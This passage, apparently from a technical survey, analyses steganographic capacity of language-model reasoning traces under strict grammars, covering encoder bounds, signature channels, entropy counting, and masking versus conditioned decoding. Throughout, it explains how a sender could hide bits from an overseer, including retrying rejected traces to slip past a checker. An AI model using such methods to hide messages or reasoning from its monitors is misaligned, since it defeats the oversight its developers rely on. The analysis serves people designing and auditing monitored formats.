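For a random message, the probability that at least one of the t samples lies in the right group is at most t/2^λ. The overseer's advantage and Bob's error rate therefore add up to at least 1 − t/2^λ − 2^−k. This limits the encoder to about log2 t hidden bits per block. With 1,024 samples, the bound permits 10 hidden bits. At 13 bits, the sum is at least about 7/8, so the encoder's output is easy to detect, hard to decode, or both.

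This proof covers only encoders that handle one block at a time with a fixed maximum number of samples. Dedić and colleagues proved a similar bound for every black-box encoder. Their channels allow only a random subset of all documents, so a document that the encoder invents is probably not allowed. They show that the encoder must therefore send documents it has drawn, and then count the messages it can send with few draws. If Alice sends l documents after N draws, she can have produced at most "N choose l" different sequences. There are 2^(lw) messages if each document carries w bits, so most messages need at least roughly l × 2^w/e draws, where e is about 2.718. For an encoder that is almost perfectly secure and reliable, they prove a minimum of 2^w/(2e) draws per document on average, and they give a method that takes 2^w.

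| Hidden bits per document | Minimum draws for any black-box encoder | Draws with their method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 190 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190,000 | 1.0 million |
| 40 | 200 billion | 1.1 trillion |

The limit is severe if Alice can request only complete traces. She needs about a thousand traces to hide 10 bits in one of them and about a million to hide 20, even if each trace has hundreds of bits of entropy. If the service lets her continue a partial trace, she can divide it into short blocks and sample each one separately. Hiding 10 bits in each of a hundred blocks then takes about 100,000 short draws, provided each block has enough min-entropy.

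Berndt (2017), in *New Results on Feasibilities and Limitations of Provable Secure Steganography*, illustrates how little can be hidden at a logarithmic rate. The words "hello world" take 88 bits in the usual computer encoding. To hide them, a method that hides only log2 n bits in an n-bit document would need a document of 2^88 bits, or tens of trillions of terabytes.

### A channel with ample entropy and almost no capacity

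An encoder that stops at t samples fails on the polynomial channel. An encoder designed for this channel would draw one more sample, compute p, replace x with k encrypted bits and add the value of p at the new x, hiding k bits in every document. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, point out that the channels of Dedić and colleagues also have efficient high-rate methods specific to them. The earlier bounds therefore limit encoders that must work on every channel. They leave open whether there is a single channel on which all efficient encoders fail, including those designed for it.

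Berndt and Liśkiewicz constructed such a channel from digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The first document in the channel is a public key, and every later document is a random message with a valid signature. The messages can be any length, so the entropy is ample.

Suppose Alice has no signing key and wants to hide 40 bits in one document. If she draws 1,000 signed messages, the chance that one of them decodes to her hidden message is about one in a billion. To communicate reliably, she almost always has to send a signed message that she never drew, and its signature has to be valid to escape detection, since the overseer can check it. An encoder that is both reliable and undetectable can therefore forge signatures. An encoder with insecurity ε and error rate ρ that takes q samples and hides λ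 bits in one document yields a forger that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε − ρ − q/2^λ.

Secure signature schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do. Berndt and Liśkiewicz use a particular scheme, built from a function of Leonid Levin's, that is secure if any signature scheme is. So if one-way functions exist, the number of bits per document that an efficient encoder can securely and reliably hide on this one channel grows at most logarithmically with the key length. Alice can still reach a logarithmic rate by choosing among her samples.

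Their proof extends to channels that look more like symbolic reasoning. In one, the first document is a logical formula, a list of clauses that each require at least one of three conditions to hold. The later documents are random solutions to the formula. Anyone can check a solution, but producing a new one from examples can be as hard as forging a signature.

Hiding bits in this channel is hard only for someone who lacks the signing key. The key's owner can use encrypted bits as the random message, sign them and send the result. This hides as many bits as the message is long, and the text has the same distribution as an ordinary signed random message.

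### Whether steganography needs one-way functions

In their 2009 version, Hopper and colleagues concluded that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions exist, "relative to an oracle" for the channel, that is, if every program may call the sampler. They had already shown how to build an encoder from a one-way function. To prove the converse, they consider a hidden message much longer than the k-bit key. An efficient overseer can't tell a stegotext paired with its hidden message from an ordinary text paired with an unrelated one. The unrelated message keeps all its entropy, but someone who knows the stegotext has at most about k bits of uncertainty about the hidden message, because the key determines it. The stegotext and its message together therefore look more random than they are, and cryptographers can turn a program that produces such output into a pseudorandom generator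 and hence into a one-way function.

Berndt and Liśkiewicz object to treating this as a general equivalence for two reasons. First, the program in the argument needs samples from the channel, and an efficient sampler for, say, natural photographs seems highly unlikely to exist. Without one, the argument doesn't produce a one-way function that a computer can evaluate by itself. Second, the definition of Hopper and colleagues limits the overseer's running time but not the encoder's. Berndt and Liśkiewicz had already shown that an encoder allowed more than polynomial time can achieve secure steganography at a nearly optimal rate on any channel with enough min-entropy, whether or not one-way functions exist.

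For efficient encoders, the equivalence fails at high rates on their signature channel, where a secure and reliable encoder that hides many bits per document would prove that one-way functions do not exist. On other channels, such as uniformly random bit strings, they show that such an encoder would prove that one-way functions exist.

Part of the disagreement is about wording, since Hopper and colleagues allowed their one-way function to call the sampler as an oracle. Both sides accept that one-way functions are enough for a logarithmic rate on every channel with sufficient min-entropy. Hopper and colleagues also state the equivalence without the oracle for efficiently sampleable channels, meaning those for which a polynomial-time program can produce documents that no efficient test can tell from real ones.

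They add that if a secure encoder needs no outside sampler, the channel must be efficiently sampleable. Anyone can sample it by choosing a random key, encoding random messages and keeping the first document each time. If these documents differed detectably from ordinary ones, the encoder would not be secure.

### Why the hardness does not protect a reasoning format

A designer might hope that a strict symbolic format resembles the signature channel, with many valid traces but no efficient way to steer towards a chosen one. Whether it does depends on how the ordinary traces are generated.

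A language model writes them with an efficient program, and masking adds only a parser and a rescaling. The cover distribution is therefore efficiently sampleable in the practical sense. (The formal definition concerns running times as the key grows, so it doesn't strictly apply to one model of fixed size.)

Efficient sampling alone does not establish a high rate. Berndt and Liśkiewicz describe their positive result as one for channels that a polynomial-time program can sample, but their formal theorems require more:

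- **From encryption to steganography.** Every document must have the distribution of the ciphertexts of a secure encryption scheme, whatever the history. Alice then simply sends her ciphertext as the document.
- **From steganography to encryption.** The channel must be efficiently sampleable and have the same distribution after every history.

A masked model does not meet the condition on ciphertexts, because its traces are equations or lines of code with very unequal probabilities and are easy to distinguish from ciphertexts. If each document is a single token, the model also fails the condition on histories, because the next token depends on the earlier ones. If each document is a whole trace, drawn independently for the same prompt, the distribution no longer depends on the history, but it still does not match that of ciphertexts. The positive theorem therefore does not show that a high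 rate is possible in a reasoning format.

Alice can hide more than in the black-box setting if she knows the next-token probabilities. In the binary-string example, she replaces the random numbers with encrypted bits, and Bob reads them back because he knows how the program assigns strings to bits. Encoders based on arithmetic coding do this for arbitrary probabilities, and Rinberg and colleagues write that language-model schemes can hide almost as many bits as the entropy of the response. Bob also needs more than in the black-box setting, because he has to compute the same probabilities as Alice. This requires the model, the prompt, the grammar and the decoding settings as well as the key.

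Alice can still hide a message when finished traces are checked. Suppose a checker rejects seven out of eight traces after the model has written them. The next-token probabilities for accepted traces are then hard to compute, but Alice doesn't need them. She puts a trial number in front of her message, encrypts both together and uses the result to choose the trace. If the checker rejects it, she raises the trial number and tries again. Each attempt looks like a fresh draw from the masked model, so the first accepted trace has the same distribution as an ordinary accepted trace. She needs eight attempts on average, just as the honest program does, and the trial number uses up a few of the hidden bits.

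It is hard to hide messages in the signature channel because the ordinary writer holds a secret that Alice lacks. A format would gain the same protection only where ordinary traces contain something Alice's program cannot produce, such as results signed by a separate machine. For those parts, she could only choose among the samples she receives. Strict rules alone, or puzzles the model solves by itself, do not give this protection, because Alice also has access to the program that writes the honest traces.

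### Approximate knowledge and the square-root law

A sender with a slightly wrong model of the cover distribution falls between the black-box encoder and the sender with exact probabilities. The total number of bits she can hide grows only with the square root of the length of the text. Filler reports that Andrew Ker first showed this for messages spread over many independent covers. Filler proved it for single covers whose elements depend on their neighbours, such as the pixels of a picture.

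Filler's simplest case fits the toy format. Suppose the model puts the smaller number first in 60% of steps, independently each time, and Alice wrongly believes that both orders are equally likely. She takes n steps from ordinary traces, uses the key to select a fraction β of them, and sets the order in each selected step according to an encrypted bit. She hides βn bits. For small β, the relative entropy between ordinary and altered texts is about

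nβ²(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p) ln 2) bits,

where p = 0.6 is the true frequency and q = 0.5 is Alice's. That comes to 0.03 × nβ². To hold it at 0.03 bits, she has to set β = 1/√n. By Cachin's bound, an overseer who never accuses an innocent sender then misses her at least 98% of the time. She can hide 100 bits in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 bits in a million.

The overseer's test is to count the steps with the smaller number first. In a million ordinary steps, the count typically varies by about 490 either way. If Alice alters 1,000 steps, she lowers the expected count by 100, which is too small to distinguish from that variation, but altering 100,000 lowers it by 10,000, which the overseer can't miss.

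Filler proves that if β shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the overseer's error rates fall towards zero as the text grows, and that if β shrinks faster, Alice can make the relative entropy as small as she likes. Alice can raise the total she hides to the order of √n × log n by also encoding information in which steps she alters. The law also matches an experiment with JPEG pictures that Filler reproduces, where the message size that kept a detector's error rate constant grew as the 0.53 power of the picture size.

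His theorem for dependent elements does not apply directly to a grammar. It assumes that every element can follow every other with positive probability, but a grammar forbids most of these pairs. It also assumes that Alice alters each element independently, which would often produce invalid text in a strict format. The simple case still applies to independent choices, such as the order of the numbers.

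The law depends on an error that doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, such as the error from imitating the traces with a different model. A sender who runs the same model with the same prompt and mask has no such error, so the total she can hide grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Alice can also reduce her error by sampling. If she estimates the 60% from N ordinary steps and then uses her estimate in all n steps she sends, the expected relative entropy is about 0.72 × n/N bits. If she samples a hundred times as many steps as she sends, that is 0.007 bits, however long the series. Her total then grows in proportion to n again. She needs more samples when she has more separate probabilities to estimate, so a format with few free choices is easier to imitate from samples than English prose.

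## Calculating the entropy that a grammar leaves

A sender who uses the same model, prompt and mask as the ordinary writer can hide almost as many bits in the traces as they have bits of entropy. A designer can therefore calculate the size of the hidden channel in a restricted format. The grammar alone gives an upper limit, but the actual figure also depends on the model's probabilities and on how the program enforces the grammar. The worked examples below use invented probabilities.

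### Counting the valid strings

Grammatical strings are easiest to count when a machine with a fixed number of states can check the format by reading one symbol at a time. Such a format has a regular grammar. Chomsky and Miller (1958) described in *Finite state languages* how to calculate the number of grammatical strings of any given length. Ten years earlier, Shannon had worked out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* how fast that number grows with length, using telegraph signals as his example.

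Suppose a trace consists of calculation steps (C) and verification steps (V), and the grammar forbids two V steps in a row. The checker needs two states. In the free state, either step may come next. In the second state, which follows a V, only a C may come next, and it returns the checker to the free state. A transition matrix A counts the ways to get from each state to itself or to the other state in one step. Its first row, for the free state, is (1, 1), and its second row is (1, 0).

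The matrix power A^n counts the paths of n steps, and the entries in its first row add up to the number of valid traces of length n. For lengths 1 to 8, these numbers are 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and 55. The grammar therefore allows 55 of the 256 possible eight-step sequences, which lowers the log-count from 8 bits to 5.8. A course note from UC Davis recommends keeping a running count of the strings that reach each state, because generating and testing every string takes exponential time.

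As n grows, the number of valid strings approaches a constant times λ^n, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. It satisfies λ² = λ + 1, so λ is about 1.618. Each step therefore adds log2 1.618, or about 0.694 bits, to the base-2 logarithm of the number of valid strings. Without the rule against VV, each step would add 1 bit.

Shannon called this long-run rate the capacity of the channel, and he allowed symbols to differ in duration. In his telegraph example, a dot takes 2 units of time, a dash 4, a space between letters 3 and a space between words 6, and no space may follow another. He calculated a capacity of 0.539 bits per unit of time. Treating a token's length in characters as its duration lets a designer express the limit per character instead of per token.

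Many programming languages and logics are not regular, because brackets can nest to any depth. Context-free grammars describe such nesting. If the grammar is unambiguous, so that each string has only one derivation, a similar recursion over its rules counts the strings. With an ambiguous grammar, the recursion counts a string once for each of its derivations, so the total is only an upper limit on the number of strings.

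If the format limits the depth of nesting, the checker again needs only a fixed number of states. Sixteen brackets can form 1,430 balanced strings, a log-count of 10.5 bits. With at most three levels of nesting, 610 strings remain, or 9.3 bits.

The entropy of a trace cannot exceed the log-count, whatever the prompt, temperature or model. Shannon also derived the next-symbol probabilities that reach this limit. In the example with C and V steps, a writer in the free state would have to choose C with probability 0.618 and V with probability 0.382.

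A masked model that gives both steps equal probability in the free state averages 0.667 bits per step, which is close to the ceiling. Two thirds of its steps start from the free state, and each of these has 1 bit of entropy. If the model instead chooses C 95% of the time in the free state, the average falls to 0.27 bits, although the grammar and its log-count are the same.

### The toy format in full

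Multiplication is enough to count the traces of the toy format. Assume that the eight calculations in a route are all different and that no two routes consist of the same eight. The writer then has four free choices:

- The eight steps can come in 8! = 40,320 orders, or 15.3 bits.
- The two numbers in each step can come in either order, which gives 2^8 = 256 possibilities, or 8 bits.
- The names can be any eight different letters in any order. That allows 26 × 25 × … × 19 possibilities, about 63 billion, or 35.9 bits.
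- The four solution routes give 2 bits.

The product is about 2.6 × 10^18 valid traces, a log-count of 61.2 bits. If every valid trace were equally likely, one solved word problem could carry nearly half of a 128-bit encryption key.

A trained model is unlikely to spread its probability so evenly. Suppose it always names the result of the first line a, the second b, and so on. In each step, it writes the two numbers in the usual order 95% of the time. It puts the steps in the usual order 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 40,319 orders at random. It chooses the four routes with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. All these choices are independent.

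The entropies of independent choices add up. The order of the numbers contributes 0.95 × log2(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log2(1/0.05) = 0.286 bits per step, or 2.29 bits over eight steps. The choice between the usual and an unusual order of the steps contributes 0.47 bits. One time in ten, a choice among 40,319 orders adds 15.3 bits, or 1.53 on average.

| Free choice | Log-count (bits) | Shannon entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) |
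|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | 15.30 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| Order of the numbers | 8.00 | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| Names | 35.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Solution route | 2.00 | 1.36 | 0.51 |
| Whole trace | 61.17 | 5.65 | 1.26 |

The Shannon entropy is about 5.6 bits, or 9% of the ceiling. A sender who knows the probabilities can hide at most 5.6 bits per trace on average, so a 128-bit key takes about 23 traces. The min-entropy is about 1.3 bits, because the most likely trace has a probability of 42%. If every trace must carry the same number of hidden bits without error, each can carry at most one.

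The names account for more than half of the ceiling but add no entropy. If the designer added the naming rule to the grammar, the log-count would fall from 61.2 to 25.3 bits, but the entropy would stay the same. The rule would still help an overseer who doesn't know the model's output distribution and would otherwise accept any names, but it wouldn't further restrict a sender who already has to imitate that distribution.

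About three quarters of the 2 bits of entropy in the order of the steps come from the one trace in ten with an unusual order. In such a trace, the order alone has an information content of 18.6 bits, more than three times the average for a whole trace. A designer who looks only at typical output will see the usual order and may conclude that little is left to choose.

If the choices depended on one another, the total would be lower. Shannon proved that the entropy of two choices together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, with equality only if they are independent. For example, if the model used an unusual order of steps only on its three less common routes, knowing the route would reveal something about the order, and adding the two rows would overstate the entropy. A designer who measures each freedom separately and adds the results therefore gets an upper limit on the total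 entropy.

### How a restriction can raise the entropy

A new rule can't increase the number of valid traces, so it never raises the log-count. But the Shannon entropy can go up if the rule forbids the traces the model is most likely to generate.

Suppose a model answers a simple question with the same English sentence 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over 1,024 symbolic traces. The choice between English and symbols has 0.47 bits of entropy, and the choice among the traces adds 10 bits one time in ten, or 1 bit on average, for a total of 1.47 bits. If the designer forbids English, each trace has a probability of 1/1,024 and the entropy rises to 10 bits. The min-entropy rises even more, from 0.15 bits to 10. The log-count hardly changes, since the rule removes only one of 1,025 texts.

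The size of this effect depends on how often the model would have written a valid text without the rule. Let v be that probability, and suppose that the program discards the invalid texts and rescales the rest. Shannon's rule for splitting a choice into two stages gives

H(all texts) = H2(v) + v × H(valid texts) + (1 − v) × H(invalid texts),

where H2(v) is the entropy of the choice between valid and invalid. The entropy that remains is therefore at most (H(all texts) − H2(v))/v. In the example, that is (1.47 − 0.47)/0.1 = 10 bits, so the rise is as large as it can be. If 99% of the model's texts are valid without the rule, enforcing it can raise the entropy by about 1% at most.

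For models that have not learned a format, v can be very small. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reports that in many structured domains fewer than 1% of unconstrained outputs satisfy the constraint. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates v at about one in ten million for the language model Qwen3-8B and a balanced-brackets format. These figures show that the condition for a large rise in entropy is common, because the valid texts all come from a part of the distribution that the model rarely uses, but they don't show that the entropy rose in those cases.

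A designer who tightens a grammar should therefore recalculate the entropy rather than assume it has fallen. An unexpected increase is less likely if the model is first trained to prefer the format, because v is then close to 1.

### Masking and conditioning on validity

Discarding invalid texts and rescaling the rest is called conditioning on validity. Each valid text x then has probability p(x)/Z, where Z is the total probability of all valid texts. Masking usually gives a different distribution. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give formulas for both distributions and show where they differ.

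Conditioning samples each permitted token v with probability proportional to p(v) × φ(v), where φ(v) is the probability that the model would complete a valid text if it continued from v without constraints. Park and colleagues call φ the expected future grammaticality. Masking is equivalent to setting φ to 1 for every token that has a valid continuation, however unlikely the model is to produce one.

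Suppose a model finds two first tokens equally likely, but would go on to complete a valid text 1% of the time after one and 99% of the time after the other. Masking permits both tokens and leaves their probabilities at one half each, so the first token has 1 bit of entropy. Conditioning gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, so the entropy is 0.08 bits. With the same model and grammar, masking therefore leaves about twelve times as much entropy in the first token as conditioning does.

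Conditioning can also leave more entropy than masking. For the 17 binary strings of Özgü and colleagues, masking leaves 3 bits and conditioning leaves 4.1. In the format with C and V steps, a model that assigns both equal probability has 0.667 bits per step under masking. Conditioning makes all valid traces equally likely, which raises the rate to the maximum of 0.694 bits per step.

Park and colleagues observed the effect in Mixtral-8x7B. They prompted it for a binary string that ends with a 1, and without a grammar about 90% of its outputs were correct. When they masked its output with the same 17-string grammar, only 30% of the strings ended with a 1, because the grammar allows only 00000 after a first 0.

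#### Which distribution do real systems use?

Conditioning is simple in principle, since a program can let the model write freely and keep only the valid texts. But when fewer than one text in a hundred is valid, this wastes most of the computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) gives this inefficiency as the reason masking was developed. XGrammar and Outlines, two widely used tools for structured output, use masking. According to Özgü and colleagues, the serving engines SGLang and vLLM both include XGrammar, and SGLang also includes Outlines.

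Such engines often use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Nie and colleagues prove that the usual combination of masking and speculative decoding still samples from the masked distribution. They also tested this with 33 combinations of model and grammar. The total variation distance between the samples and the masked distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of texts, was never more than 0.007.

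The distance between masking and conditioning was often far larger. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of 16 brackets nested at most three levels deep, it reached 0.996, although the log-count of this format is only 9.3 bits.

These distances matter to both Alice and the overseer. Suppose a service masks its output, and Alice encodes her message so that the brackets follow the conditional distribution. Every string she sends is valid, but an overseer who knows both distributions and considers them equally likely beforehand can tell them apart from a single string with 99.8% accuracy. If the overseer wrongly expects the conditional distribution from a service that masks, the overseer will mistake honest output for hidden messages.

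The cover distribution is therefore the one that the deployed decoder produces, and researchers keep adding new decoders:

- **ASAp**, the method of Park and colleagues, starts as masking. After each sample, it lowers its estimates of φ for the tokens that led towards invalid text. Its distribution slowly approaches the conditional one, so the probability of the next trace depends on the samples the program has already drawn.
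- **SHIM**, by Özgü and colleagues, uses a small model to estimate φ. They train it on 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar and add the logarithm of its estimate to the score of each permitted token. On average it comes four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than masking does, measured by relative entropy, and takes at most 1.25 times as long.
- **Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling** samples exactly from the conditional distribution. When it rejects a text, it also rules out nearby continuations that would inevitably break the constraint.

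*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with reinforcement learning to work under the grammar. This training changes the probabilities but not the mask applied to them, so any entropy calculated beforehand is out of date.

Changing the decoder can greatly change the output even when the model, grammar and prompt stay fixed. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B with each method for a series of small programming problems. On one string-manipulation problem, masking produced a correct program 12 times and ASAp 1,588 times. On another, masking succeeded 363 times and ASAp only 69. Park and colleagues also report that ASAp often converges slowly and had barely improved on some problems after 2,000 samples. In those cases, its cover distribution was neither the masked nor the conditional one.

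#### Estimating the entropy of a real decoder

Masking has a practical advantage for anyone who wants to calculate the entropy. A program can compute the exact probability of any trace. To estimate the entropy per trace, it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws many traces with the deployed decoder and a fixed prompt.
2. At every token of each trace, it computes the entropy of the masked next-token distribution.
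3. It adds these entropies over the trace and averages the totals over all traces.

Averaging the information content of whole traces gives the same result in the long run, usually with more noise. In the toy format, the information content of a trace has a standard deviation of about 6.3 bits, so the average over a thousand traces has a standard error of about 0.2 bits.

A sample can miss rare traces, but if their total probability is m, they add at most H2(m) + m × log-count to the entropy. For the toy format and m = 1/1,000, that is 0.07 bits. Counting the traces is therefore useful even when the log-count is far above the entropy.

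Conditioning makes the entropy harder to calculate. The program has p(x), but it must divide this by Z, the probability that a free text is valid, to get the probability of x among valid texts. The entropy is the average of log2(1/p(x)) over valid texts, minus log2(1/Z). If 1% of free texts are valid, the last term is 6.6 bits, and a few thousand free texts are enough to estimate it well. If one in ten million is valid, the term is about 23 bits, and the program would need hundreds of millions of free texts to estimate it as accurately.

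Nie and colleagues prove that computing φ exactly for context-free grammars is #P-hard, even if the language model draws every token independently. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, which computer scientists believe no efficient program can do. But φ can be computed for small formats. Nie and colleagues did so for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings and removed the gap between the two distributions almost completely.

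### Bits per token, per trace and per task

Formats differ in length, so how they compare depends on whether entropy is measured per trace or per token. If each step in the toy format takes six tokens, a trace has 48 tokens, and its 5.65 bits come to 0.12 bits per token. Two invented alternatives show that the per-token figure can be misleading on its own.

| Way of writing the solution | Tokens | Bits per token | Bits per trace |
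|---|---|---|---|
| English explanation | 150 | 0.50 | 75 |
| Toy format | 48 | 0.12 | 5.65 |
| Formal proof with every inference written out | 2,000 | 0.10 | 200 |

The formal proof has the lowest entropy per token but the highest per trace. Using it instead of English would cut the entropy per token by a factor of five and increase the entropy per trace. The toy format has less entropy per token than English and is also shorter, so it has less entropy per trace too.

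Shannon described a similar trade-off in Basic English, which has a vocabulary of only 850 words. The writer has less choice at each word but needs more words for the same content. A grammar with few symbols can have the same effect on reasoning, since a model may need many small steps for an inference that takes one sentence of prose.

The entropy per trace understates the total for a task that involves more than one trace. An AI agent may write a trace for every action, and a hundred traces of 5.65 bits add up to 565 bits. Rejected attempts also add entropy if the receiver can see them. Suppose a checker rejects seven out of eight traces, and the log contains only the accepted trace and the number of attempts. The number of attempts has 4.3 bits of entropy, nearly as much as the toy trace. If the sender controls when an attempt succeeds, that number can also carry hidden bits.

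The right unit for measuring entropy depends on what the overseer is worried about. The total entropy across all the tasks that one receiver can observe matters most when the concern is a leaked encryption key. Bits per token are useful for comparing two decoders on texts of similar length.

### When the capacity is exactly zero

Shannon proved that entropy is zero only if one outcome is certain. Under perfect security, the capacity is therefore zero if and only if, given the prompt, the ordinary writer would produce one particular trace with probability 1. A designer can arrange this through the format or the decoder.

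In the first case, the grammar and its checks accept only one trace for each problem, so the log-count is zero. In the toy format, they would have to prescribe the letters, the order of the numbers, the order of the steps and the route. The overseer does not need to know anything about the model, because any trace other than the accepted one fails the check.

In the second case, the decoder runs at zero temperature (greedy decoding). *GrammarRL* targets this setting and reports that its training improves greedy decoding under a grammar by 9.8 points on average over three tasks. The entropy here is zero, even if the log-count is 61.2 bits. This protects against steganography only if the overseer knows which trace to expect. An overseer who only checks the grammar would accept any of the 2.6 × 10^18 valid traces. To notice a substitution, the overseer has to rerun the model and compare the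 results.

A format that gives the writer only one free choice per trace still has the entropy of that choice. A growth rate of zero does not imply zero capacity either. Suppose a trace has 1,023 lines with prescribed content, and the writer may put a single marker before any of them or at the end. The largest eigenvalue for this format is 1, so the log-count per line approaches zero as traces get longer. But the marker has 1,024 possible positions, so its position can carry 10 bits.

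The result also depends on perfect security. If Alice accepts some risk of discovery, she can occasionally send a valid trace that the decoder would never produce. Under Cachin's definition with ε = 0.01, up to 0.7% of her traces can be of this kind. An overseer who repeats the run will recognise any such trace as impossible, so Alice is relying on the overseer not to check those traces.

The calculation treats the prompt as fixed. Someone who chooses which problems the model solves, or how to word them, can hide a message in that choice even if every trace is fully determined.

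## Restricted formats studied in cryptography: pattern languages, ciphertexts and signatures

Cryptographers have studied how to hide messages in formats at least as strict as any reasoning grammar. Some are templates with blanks to fill in. Others are ciphertexts and digital signatures, where changing a single bit can make the text invalid.

### Templates with blanks

A pattern is a string of fixed symbols and variables. Its language is the set of all strings made by replacing its variables with text, using the same text each time a variable occurs. For example, replacing v1 with k and v2 with 3 in the pattern "v1 = v2; print(v1)" gives "k = 3; print(k)". The string "k = 3; print(m)" is not in the language, because the two occurrences of v1 get different text. Berndt mentions filled-in forms as a practical example of a pattern language.

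Repeated variables are a problem for a sender who alters one symbol at a time, since changing one copy makes the string invalid. Berndt and Reischuk (2016), in *Steganography Based on Pattern Languages*, found a way to change all the copies together. In the version for strings of 0s and 1s, Alice proceeds as follows:

1. She encrypts her message, so that its bits look random.
2. She uses a keyed function to assign every position in the text to a group, with one group for each encrypted bit.
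3. She draws a length for the text of each variable, with the same probabilities as the ordinary writer.
4. She fills in the variables so that a group contains an odd number of 1s if its bit is 1, and an even number if its bit is 0. If several fillings do this, she picks one at random.

Bob forms the same groups with the key and counts the 1s in each. He doesn't need to know the pattern.

Berndt gives the example v1 v2 0 0 v2 0 v1 v1, where v1 stands for one symbol a and v2 for three symbols b, c and d. The text is then

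a b c d 0 0 b c d 0 a a.

Suppose the first group contains positions 3, 6, 9 and 12, the second 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the third 2, 5, 8 and 11. To hide the bits 110, Alice has to solve three equations, in which only odd or even matters:

- a + c + d = 1
- a + b + d = 1
- a + b + c = 0

The solutions give the texts 000100001000 and 011000110000. Each of the eight possible three-bit messages corresponds to exactly two of the sixteen possible texts. If the encrypted bits are random, Alice therefore sends each text with probability 1/16, just like a writer who fills the blanks at random.

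The method fails when the equations have no solution. Berndt proves that this is very unlikely if the number of freely chosen symbols is at least the length of the pattern and at least (2ec)², where c is the number of encrypted bits and e is about 2.718. If the keyed functions are also pseudorandom, any efficient overseer has only a negligible advantage. The number of hidden bits then grows with the square root of the length of the text.

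The condition is very conservative, requiring about 296,000 free symbols for 100 encrypted bits. Repeated variables cause most of the difficulty in the proof, because one symbol then affects several groups. If every variable occurs only once, each free symbol belongs to a single group, and the equations have a solution whenever every group contains a free symbol. About 1,160 free symbols are then enough for 100 bits, with a failure probability below 0.1%.

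A pattern with many variables can still leave little room for hidden messages, because Berndt allows a variable to stand for an empty string. In the pattern v1 v2 v1 v3 … v1 vn, the writer could replace v1 with one symbol and leave all the other variables empty. The text would then be a long run of that symbol, and the only free choice would be which symbol to use.

#### What Alice has to know

Alice needs the pattern and the probabilities of the variables' lengths. Efficient programs can learn some kinds of pattern from examples, including those with a fixed number of variables and those in which no variable repeats. For other patterns, Berndt assumes that she is given this information. Deciding whether a string fits an arbitrary pattern is NP-hard, so no known efficient program can do it in all cases. Alice avoids the problem by building each text from the pattern instead of analysing a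 finished one.

Berndt's proof also assumes that all fillings of the same length are equally likely. This is a strong assumption for real forms, where some surnames are far more common than others, and for code, where programmers and models use certain names more often. A sender who filled the blanks uniformly in such forms or code would be easy to detect. She would have to combine the method with knowledge of the actual probabilities, as encoders based on arithmetic coding do.

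Liśkiewicz, Reischuk and Wölfel, in *Security Levels in Steganography*, call a setting like this the grey-box model, because the encoder starts with partial knowledge of the channel. They had already found a method for channels described by monomials. A monomial fixes some positions of a string at 0 or 1 and leaves the others free, so it is a pattern in which each variable stands for a single bit and appears only once. According to Berndt, that method also hides up to about √n bits in a text of length n. His own result extends this rate to texts with repeated parts and parts of varying length.

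The two results use different notions of security. For monomials, the overseer, like Alice, has to learn from examples which monomial is in use. Liśkiewicz and colleagues defend this weaker standard by arguing that the usual definition counts a method as insecure if one specialised test detects it on one channel, even though it might escape detection on nearly all others. They also construct an efficient method for the channels on which Dedić and colleagues had proved that high-rate hiding is insecure or slow, and show that an overseer who doesn't know which channel is in use will rarely detect the method.

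The weaker standard might be enough against an outsider who sees a few reasoning traces from an unknown system. Alice needs the stricter standard against the system's developer, who can run the model and compute the probability of any trace.

### Hidden messages in valid signatures

A digital signature has a much stricter format than a filled-in form, because almost every string of the right length fails verification. According to Berndt, the prisoners' problem came from a question about cryptographic formats. During the SALT II arms-control talks of the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to verify the number of armed missile silos without revealing which ones were armed. The proposed procedure relied on encryption, and the United States suggested using a Soviet method. Simmons noticed that some encryption methods would let the Soviets learn through a hidden channel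 which silos were armed.

Simmons called such a channel subliminal. In a signature scheme, it exists if the signer makes a random choice for each signature. A later scheme by Claus Schnorr shows the mechanism clearly. Alice has a secret number x, and everyone knows g^x, where g generates a group of q elements in which recovering x from g^x is hard. To sign a text, she does the following:

1. She picks a random number k below q and computes R = g^k.
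2. She computes c, a hash of R and the text.
3. She computes s = k + cx, keeping only the remainder after division by q. The signature is the pair (R, s).

Anyone can check that g^s equals R × (g^x)^c. For a given text and R, exactly one value of s passes. But Bob can calculate k = s − cx if he knows x. Alice can therefore use an encrypted message as k, and nobody without x or the encryption key can tell it from a random number. If q is about 2^256, every signature can carry about 256 hidden bits.

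A randomly chosen pair (R, s) is a valid signature with a probability of about 2^−256, but the signer has 2^256 valid signatures to choose from. The number of choices open to someone who can satisfy a check deliberately therefore does not depend on how hard the check is to satisfy by accident.

The high rate comes at a price, because Bob can now sign in Alice's name. If she doesn't want to give him x, she can fall back on the slow black-box method and re-sign the same text until a keyed function of the signature gives the bits she wants. (A sender without the signing key is in the position of the encoder on Berndt and Liśkiewicz's signature channel, where high-rate hiding is infeasible.)

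### Replacing the program that encrypts

In an algorithm-substitution attack, someone replaces a program that a user trusts with one that leaks secrets through its normal output. Young and Yung began developing the general idea in the 1990s under the name kleptography. After Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway formalised the attack for encryption in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (2014). They consider the attack plausible but offer no evidence that any agency uses it.

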